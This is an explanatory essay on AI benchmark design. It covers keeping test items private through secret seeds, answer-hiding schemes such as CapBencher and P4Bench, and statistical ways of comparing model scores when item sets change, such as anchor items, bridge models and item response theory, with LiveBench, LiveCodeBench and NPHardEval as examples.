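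Python's documentation warns against using its standard generator for security, because someone who sees enough of its output can predict what comes next. Giving consecutive seeds to consecutive items is also unsafe, because anyone who finds one item's seed can work out all the others. An organiser can avoid both problems by computing each item's seed as the hash of a long secret and the item's number.

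### What the provider of a hosted model sees

A company whose model is taking the test can easily obtain three items. The organiser has to send each question to the provider's computers to get an answer from a hosted model, and the provider may store it. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, contrast this with school exams, where a pupil remembers a few questions at most. A provider can keep every question word for word, and the organiser cannot prevent this through its own secrecy.

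Stored prompts usually don't include the answers, but this is weak protection. A provider can have people or a stronger model solve the questions, and if the generator is public, it can often compute the answers directly. Test questions could also end up in training data without any intent to cheat, along with millions of ordinary conversations.

A provider can promise not to store prompts or train on them, but outsiders cannot check that it keeps the promise. The organiser can avoid sending prompts to the provider by running the model on its own machines, if the developer allows this. Otherwise the safest course is to retire a seed once a hosted model has seen its items, so that the 1,000 questions the provider could have stored are never used for scoring again. This is far easier with a generator than with a benchmark of hand-written questions, because each version of a model requires only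 a new seed.

If an organiser tests one provider's model in March and its next version in June with the same private seed, the provider may have trained the second version on the test. Testing all models within a few days leaves little time for this training. Scale AI, which sells training data and runs a set of private leaderboards called SEAL, instead blocks models that may already have seen the prompts.

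Giving each provider its own seed would stop one company from using items that another had leaked. The models would then answer different questions, but this reduces precision only slightly when each template has many instances. For most organisers, one shared seed and a short testing period are probably simpler.

### Private questions and a public method

Truong and colleagues argue that organisers should keep a benchmark's content private and make its design public. They define the content as the questions, the answers, the rule for matching a model's output to an answer, and the method for combining marks into a score. The design is what the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so.

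They support this partly with economic theory. In models where one side sets a test and the other can spend effort on gaming it, some randomness or secrecy often reduces the gaming. For example, a developer who doesn't know which of two skills will count for more has a reason to work on both. But the results depend on the assumptions, as they acknowledge. If preparing for a test really improves a model, openness can be better.

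They also compare five existing tests.

| Test | Content | Design |
|---|---|---|
| SAT (US college admissions) | Private while in use | Detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades |
| US government's face recognition test (FRVT) | Private, often even after the evaluation | Published protocols and reports, with limited detail on the tasks |
| SEAL | Private | Broad categories public, many details hidden |
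| Chatbot Arena | New prompts from users, with a publicly known scoring rule | Open evaluation procedure |
| HELM (Stanford University) | Almost entirely public | Fully documented |

Selective reporting is possible even when questions are secret or constantly changing, as Chatbot Arena shows. People there vote on anonymous answers from two models, and Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of its Llama 4 model but published only the strongest result. If the versions had been equally good, the best of 27 would have scored about two standard deviations above the average by luck alone. This is equivalent to picking the best seed, except that the choice is among models. Publishing the score of every version tested would prevent it, although committing to a seed would not.

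The case studies illustrate the options well, but they can't show which arrangement works best, because the five tests differ in almost everything and the paper doesn't measure how much contamination any of them prevented. SEAL also has a conflict of interest that secrecy makes harder to examine. Scale AI sells training data to the developers whose models it judges, so that data may resemble the tests.

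The proposal is also unclear about whether the scoring rule should be public. It treats the rule for matching answers as content, which should stay private, but lists scoring criteria among the parts of the design that should be public. The audit by Berriche and colleagues showed that changing such a rule can change a score substantially. Organisers should at least publish the scoring rule when they retire a seed, since outsiders can't check the scores without it.

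A generator's code documents exactly what the test measures, but it also contains every template. Developers can practise on the code if the organiser publishes it, but nobody outside can find the bugs if it stays private. Publishing the code and hiding only the seed is better for most purposes, because a bug affects every score, and an organiser can use unfamiliar templates or outside tasks to detect practice.

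Truong and colleagues also discuss full openness, whose supporters say that hidden tests favour those with privileged access, and full secrecy, whose supporters say that models will memorise anything public. Retiring seeds largely addresses both concerns, because items stay secret only while they are used for scoring, and then everyone can study them. The organisers of the face recognition test have a reason to keep old data secret, because new photographs of real people are expensive to collect, but an organiser with a generator can replace old items at almost no cost.

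### Publishing the questions but not the answers

Two other designs leave the questions public and protect the answers. One of them, P4Bench, keeps its answers hidden and verifies them with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince people that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For example, someone could prove that they had solved a Sudoku without showing any of the missing numbers. Outsiders therefore don't have to take the hidden answers entirely on trust.

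A proof that the hidden answer matches the reference code's output can be valid even if the answer is wrong, as could happen with PACIFIC's faulty periodic-table instruction. A proof also cannot stop people from solving the published problems and posting their solutions online, where the next model may train on them. The method should work best for problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check.

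CapBencher instead publishes answers that are partly random. A train question in this style might end with "Add either 1 or 2 to the distance, choosing at random." If the distance is 203 km, 204 and 205 are both reasonable answers, but the answer key contains only one of them, chosen at random in advance. A model that can solve every question will score about 50%. If a model scores well above that, it has probably had access to the key.

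With 1,000 questions, chance moves a perfect model's score by about 1.6 points, so a score of 55% would be strong evidence of a leak. The alarm is less sensitive for weaker models. Suppose a model can solve a share $p$ of the questions and has memorised a share $m$ of the key. Its expected score is

$$m + (1-m)\frac{p}{2},$$

which exceeds 50% only if

$$m > \frac{1-p}{2-p}.$$

The threshold is 23% for a model that can solve 70% of the questions, so such a model could memorise a fifth of the key and still score below the limit.

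The random answers also make it harder to compare models. If two models can solve 70% and 80% of the questions, they score 35% and 40%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5 while the noise grows slightly. In an unpaired comparison, an organiser needs about five times as many questions to detect the difference. A generator can easily produce the extra questions, but the organiser has to pay for the models' answers.

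CapBencher's alarm responds to leaks of the published key. If a developer works out the true distances and trains a model on them, the model's score can rise to at most 50%, and the alarm does not go off. With a public train generator, working out the distances takes no effort, because anyone can compute them from the three numbers in each question. Hiding the answers, as P4Bench does, wouldn't prevent this either.

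## Comparing scores when the test items have changed

Suppose model X scores 60% on item set A in spring, and model Y scores 66% on item set B in autumn. Y may be the better model, but B may also have easier items, the generator or the scoring may have changed between rounds, or Y may have been lucky. The two scores alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, because both the model and the items changed.

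A change in scoring is the easiest of these to overlook. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, changed the human baseline for each level on 14 April from the second-best human to the median one, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). It also raised the maximum score for a level from 1 to 1.15 times that baseline. Both changes make the scoring more generous, so a model's score could rise even if the model had not improved. At least three of the games changed on the same day, which could have moved scores either way.

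### A new seed, a new version or new questions

If only the seed has changed, any difference in difficulty between the two sets is due to chance, and the organiser can calculate how much scores are likely to differ as a result. With the variances assumed earlier, and 100 templates with ten instances each, one model's scores on two seeds would typically differ by about 1.3 points. A difference of 5 points would suggest that something besides the seed had changed.

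A new version of the generator, even one that only fixes a bug, can shift scores on every seed, and adding more items doesn't average out the shift. For example, redrawing the number of hours whenever it is 1 removes a tenth of the train questions, which were easy because they needed no multiplication. If a model solves 95% of the easy questions and 65% of the others, the fix lowers its score from 68% to 65%.

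With newly collected questions, the organiser has much less control over what changes. *RealClawBench* (2026) builds its tasks from developers' real sessions with AI agents. The same procedure produced 281 tasks from the first period and 34 from the second. The two sets of sessions were similar but not identical, because developers' requests had shifted. With only 34 tasks, a score has a standard error of up to 8.6 points, which would hide a moderate change in difficulty. Questions about recent events are also especially hard for models whose training ended before those events.

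### Testing every model again

The cleanest remedy is to test all the models on the new items. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) measured how well 80 open models predicted the same 7,000 samples of text from July 2026. This comparison needs no correction for difficulty, but later models may train on those texts, so the organiser has to collect new ones and test all the models again.

With 50 models and 1,000 new items, each round takes 50,000 answers. That costs $500 at one cent per answer, or $250,000 at $5 per agent task. The method also fails if the provider has retired model X.

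When only a few items have changed, organisers can rerun just those. *AusClinBench* (2026), a 142-item test of Australian clinical policy, changed the format of nine items in one release and reran all 25 models on those nine, which meant 225 combinations of model and item instead of 3,550. A later release corrected one answer key and rescored the stored replies without running any model, but had to leave the results for one variant of the question unmeasured.

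### Dated snapshots

A snapshot is a frozen, labelled copy of a test. Each release of *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, freezes the tasks, websites, code and system images. Corrections go into a new release, and only scores from the same release are comparable. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical benchmark with weekly updates, publishes snapshots with checksums and uses a specific version of its AI grader.

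Snapshots take little effort and show readers which scores they can compare. But they don't make the scores of X and Y comparable, because the two models were tested on different snapshots. Y could be tested on the spring snapshot too, but if that has been public since spring, Y's training data may include it.

### Keeping some old items

Exam boards faced this problem long before language models existed. They give different versions of an exam on different dates, so that early candidates can't tell later ones the questions, and they need a given grade to mean the same on each date. Adjusting the scores for differences in difficulty is called test equating. In the common-item design, both versions share some questions, called anchor items. If the autumn candidates do as well as the spring candidates on the anchor items but worse on the whole exam, the autumn exam was probably harder.

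The same method works for models. Suppose sets A and B share 100 items. Model X gets 58% of them right and model Y gets 69%. Y leads by 11 points on the shared items but by only 6 when X is scored on all of A and Y on all of B, so B is about 5 points harder.

The anchor items must resemble the rest of the test, and there must be enough of them. With 100 items, and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results, the 11-point gap has a standard error of almost 5 points. Y also must not have seen the items before. If it had memorised 10% of them, its score without memorisation would be about 66%, and its real lead would be about 8 points. The provider of a hosted model can store every question, so old items are less reliable anchors for models than for people.

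### Bridge models

A bridge model is a frozen model scored on both tests, like the older models in the comparison of public and private seeds. Suppose it scores 62% on A and 57% on B.

| Model | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | |
| Y | | 66% |
| Bridge | 62% | 57% |

The bridge model hasn't changed, so B appears to be about 5 points harder. Y would therefore have scored about 71% on A, and its lead over X is nearer 11 points than 6. Another way to get this result is to compare each model with the bridge on the same items. Y beats it by 9 points and X trails it by 2:

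$$(66 - 57) - (60 - 62) = 11.$$

Exam boards sometimes compare two versions of a test by having one group of people take both. Benchmark organisers can do the same with a frozen model, which, unlike people, doesn't get tired or learn from the first version. They have to run only one extra model on each new set.

The calculation depends on three assumptions. One is that the bridge model was not trained on A. If it had memorised about 7% of A, it would have scored 59% on A without memorisation. B would then be only 2 points harder than A, and Y's lead would be 8 points. The safest bridge is a model with downloadable weights whose training ended before A existed. The organiser can keep a copy and use it even if the provider retires the model. X must not have been trained on A either, since the bridge can't correct for that.

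The calculation also assumes that sampling error is small. If each set has 1,000 independent items and two models' results on the same item have a correlation of 0.5, the 11-point lead has a standard error of 2.2 points and a 95% interval of about 7 to 15 points. With 100 items in each set, the standard error is 6.9 points, and the lead could be due to chance.

The assumption most likely to fail is that B is harder by the same amount for every model. An organiser can check this by using several bridge models from different developers, preferably with scores close to those of X and Y. The correction is believable if five bridge models all lose between 4 and 6 points, but no single correction is safe if one loses 1 point and another loses 12.

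An organiser with many bridges can also fit a line relating old scores to new ones instead of assuming a constant shift. Image recognition research described in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) supports this. Models did noticeably worse on new test sets made by the original procedure, but their ranking stayed largely the same, and the old and new scores were closely related. Talwar warns that the risk of contamination is much larger for language models.

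If only the seed has changed, correcting with a single bridge can make the comparison less accurate. The templates stay the same, so there is little difference in difficulty to remove, and the bridge adds its own random error. With 100 templates, ten instances of each, and the variances and correlations assumed earlier, items and runs contribute an error of about 1.3 points to Y's lead without the correction and 1.7 with it. The bridge is more useful here as a check, since a large change in its score would give the organiser reason to look for a change in the generator.

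### Log-odds and item response theory

Adding 5 points to every score on B gives absurd results near the top of the scale, because a model with 97% would get 102%. It is safer to make the correction in log-odds, which for a score $p$ are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The bridge model's log-odds are 0.490 on A and 0.282 on B, a difference of 0.208. Y's log-odds on B are 0.663. Adding 0.208 gives 0.871, or 70.5%, so Y leads X by 10.5 points.

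| Score on B | Estimate for A, adding 5 points | Estimate for A, adding 0.208 to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 6.1% |
| 30% | 35% | 34.5% |
| 66% | 71% | 70.5% |
| 90% | 95% | 91.7% |
| 97% | 102% | 97.5% |

The two methods nearly agree in the middle of the scale and differ most at the ends. The maximum score limits gains near 100%, and a model near 0% may fail even the easier items.

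Log-odds are also the basis of item response theory, the statistical method behind many modern exams. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each test-taker $j$ an ability $\theta_j$ and each item $i$ a difficulty $b_i$. The probability of a correct answer is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j - b_i)}},$$

so the log-odds are simply $\theta_j - b_i$. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of solving an item with a difficulty of 0, and a 50% chance if the difficulty is 1. For a model with an ability of 4, the same increase in difficulty lowers the chance only from 98% to 95%. For a whole test with easy and hard items, a constant shift in log-odds is only an approximation.

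An analyst estimates all abilities and difficulties together from the item-level results. This puts X and Y on one scale if the two item sets share some anchor items or, when they share none, if a bridge model has taken both sets. More elaborate versions also account for lucky guesses and for how well each item separates strong test-takers from weak ones.

Exam boards can fit item response models, such as the Rasch model, to the answers of thousands of candidates. A leaderboard may have only 50 language models, many of them closely related, so its estimates are much less certain. The Rasch model also gives each item a single difficulty, but a leaked item is easier for a language model that has memorised it than for another of equal ability. With a generator, it makes sense to estimate one difficulty per template, because language models have already answered earlier items from the templates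 but not the new items.

### What LiveBench, LiveCodeBench and NPHardEval do

*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) tests mathematics, coding, reasoning and other skills with a mix of collected and generated questions. White, Dooley and colleagues planned to replace about a sixth of the questions in each update, mainly those from the oldest and easiest tasks, and to publish the new questions a month later. They limit the leaderboard to 50 models so that testing them all on about 200 new questions takes no more than 10,000 answers. Older models therefore drop off the leaderboard, and a reader may not find an old and a new model in the same release.

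LiveBench has in effect used bridge models by tracking the average score of the models present in every version, which fell by about 1.2% after two updates. White and colleagues present this drop as evidence that the benchmark is getting harder, and don't propose it as a correction to old scores. They also report rank correlations above 0.997 between successive versions, but each update left more than 85% of the questions unchanged, so the rankings could hardly have differed much.

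LiveBench's updates were meant to be monthly, but its paper, which includes models from November 2024, lists only two since the launch in June. *Position* (2026), a paper on claims of state-of-the-art performance, still describes monthly updates that replace a sixth of the questions. It counts 21 tasks in seven categories, up from 18 in six. The overall score is the average of the category scores, so adding a category can change it even if every old question stays the same. For example, a model that averages 60% in six categories and scores 39% in a seventh falls to 57% overall. Removing a task can also change the overall score. LiveBench dropped a reasoning task in June 2024 because ambiguous parsing had produced misleading results.

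A LiveBench score therefore needs a release date. Epoch AI's *LiveBench* page explains that each release fixes the tasks and scoring rules, so models can be compared within a release. Inspect Evals' *LiveBench* page documents software that runs the test and lets users pick a release by date. The page also warns that an update could break the code if a new type of task needs a different scoring method.

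LiveCodeBench keeps its old problems and records when each was published, so Jain and colleagues can compare two models on the problems published after both models' training ended. The scores are directly comparable because both models are tested on the same problems. Users can also use saved results to recalculate scores for a different period.

The method needs a steady supply of new problems. According to a wiki article on the benchmark by Jain and colleagues, the latest public release as of 10 July 2026 was release_v6, with 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. A model trained on later data may have seen any of them. For a model whose training ended in January 2025, only the 175 or so problems added in the last release are new, which gives a standard error of up to 3.8 points. The labels are also confusing, since "release_v5" means all 880 problems up to January 2025, while "v5"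 means only the 167 added in that update.

NPHardEval generates puzzles based on nine problems from computer science, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Hugging Face describes it as having 900 questions at ten levels of difficulty, with monthly updates. But the project page, casmlab's *NPHardEval*, lists only two versions of the data, from December 2023 and January 2024. The second replaced every item, and the organisers kept the first in a separate folder. By February 2025, the benchmark's public result files were about a year old.

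New items for NPHardEval are easy to generate, but updates seem to have stopped after the first. Someone has to run the models and maintain the leaderboard, and outsiders can't easily take over because the organisers withheld the generating code to prevent cheating. Anyone can link the two versions by running a bridge model on both, but the choice of model matters. In casmlab's results, Phi-1.5 scored 0% on two of the three groups of problems. Its score on those groups couldn't fall if the new items were harder, so it would be useless as a bridge there.

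Chen and colleagues rated benchmarks on whether their difficulty stays stable when the items change. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench got no credit, while NPHardEval got at least partial credit. This fits how the benchmarks get new items, since the first two collect questions and NPHardEval generates them with fixed settings.

### Raising the difficulty

When the best models approach 100%, a test can no longer separate them, and an organiser with a generator can choose harder settings. Scores from before and after the change then cannot be compared directly. If the best score was 96% last year and is 61% on the harder items this year, a chart shows a large drop, even though the models may have improved.

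Small, regular increases in difficulty can be more misleading because they leave no visible break in a chart of scores. White and colleagues loosely aim for tasks on which the top models succeed 30% to 70% of the time, and they replace the easiest tasks first. If they meet this target, LiveBench's top score will stay in roughly the same range however much models improve, so a flat top score is not evidence that progress has stopped.

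The usual way to keep scores comparable is to run both settings for one round. Suppose last year's model scores 96% on the old setting and 40% on the new one, and this year's model scores 61% on the new one. The 21-point lead is a difference of 0.85 in log-odds. The same log-odds difference on the old setting would raise the score from 96% to about 98%. The old test would have shown almost no progress because it had too few hard items left.

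This conversion is only rough, because harder settings don't affect all models and tasks equally. Longer problems, for example, hurt a model with a small output limit more. In Reasoning Gym, harder settings hurt o3-mini much more on code tasks than on graph tasks, so an organiser should link scores separately for each type of task. Progress is also hard to track in VNN-COMP, because teams tune their programs to each year's tasks.

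An organiser can avoid the break by including many difficulty levels from the start and reporting the level at which a model gets half the items right. If last year's best model reached level 6 and this year's reaches level 9, the improvement is easy to understand as long as nobody has redefined the levels. The scale also has no upper limit as long as the generator can make harder items. Items far above or below a model's level provide little information about it, so the organiser can test a few items at each level first and do the rest of the testing where accuracy starts to fall.
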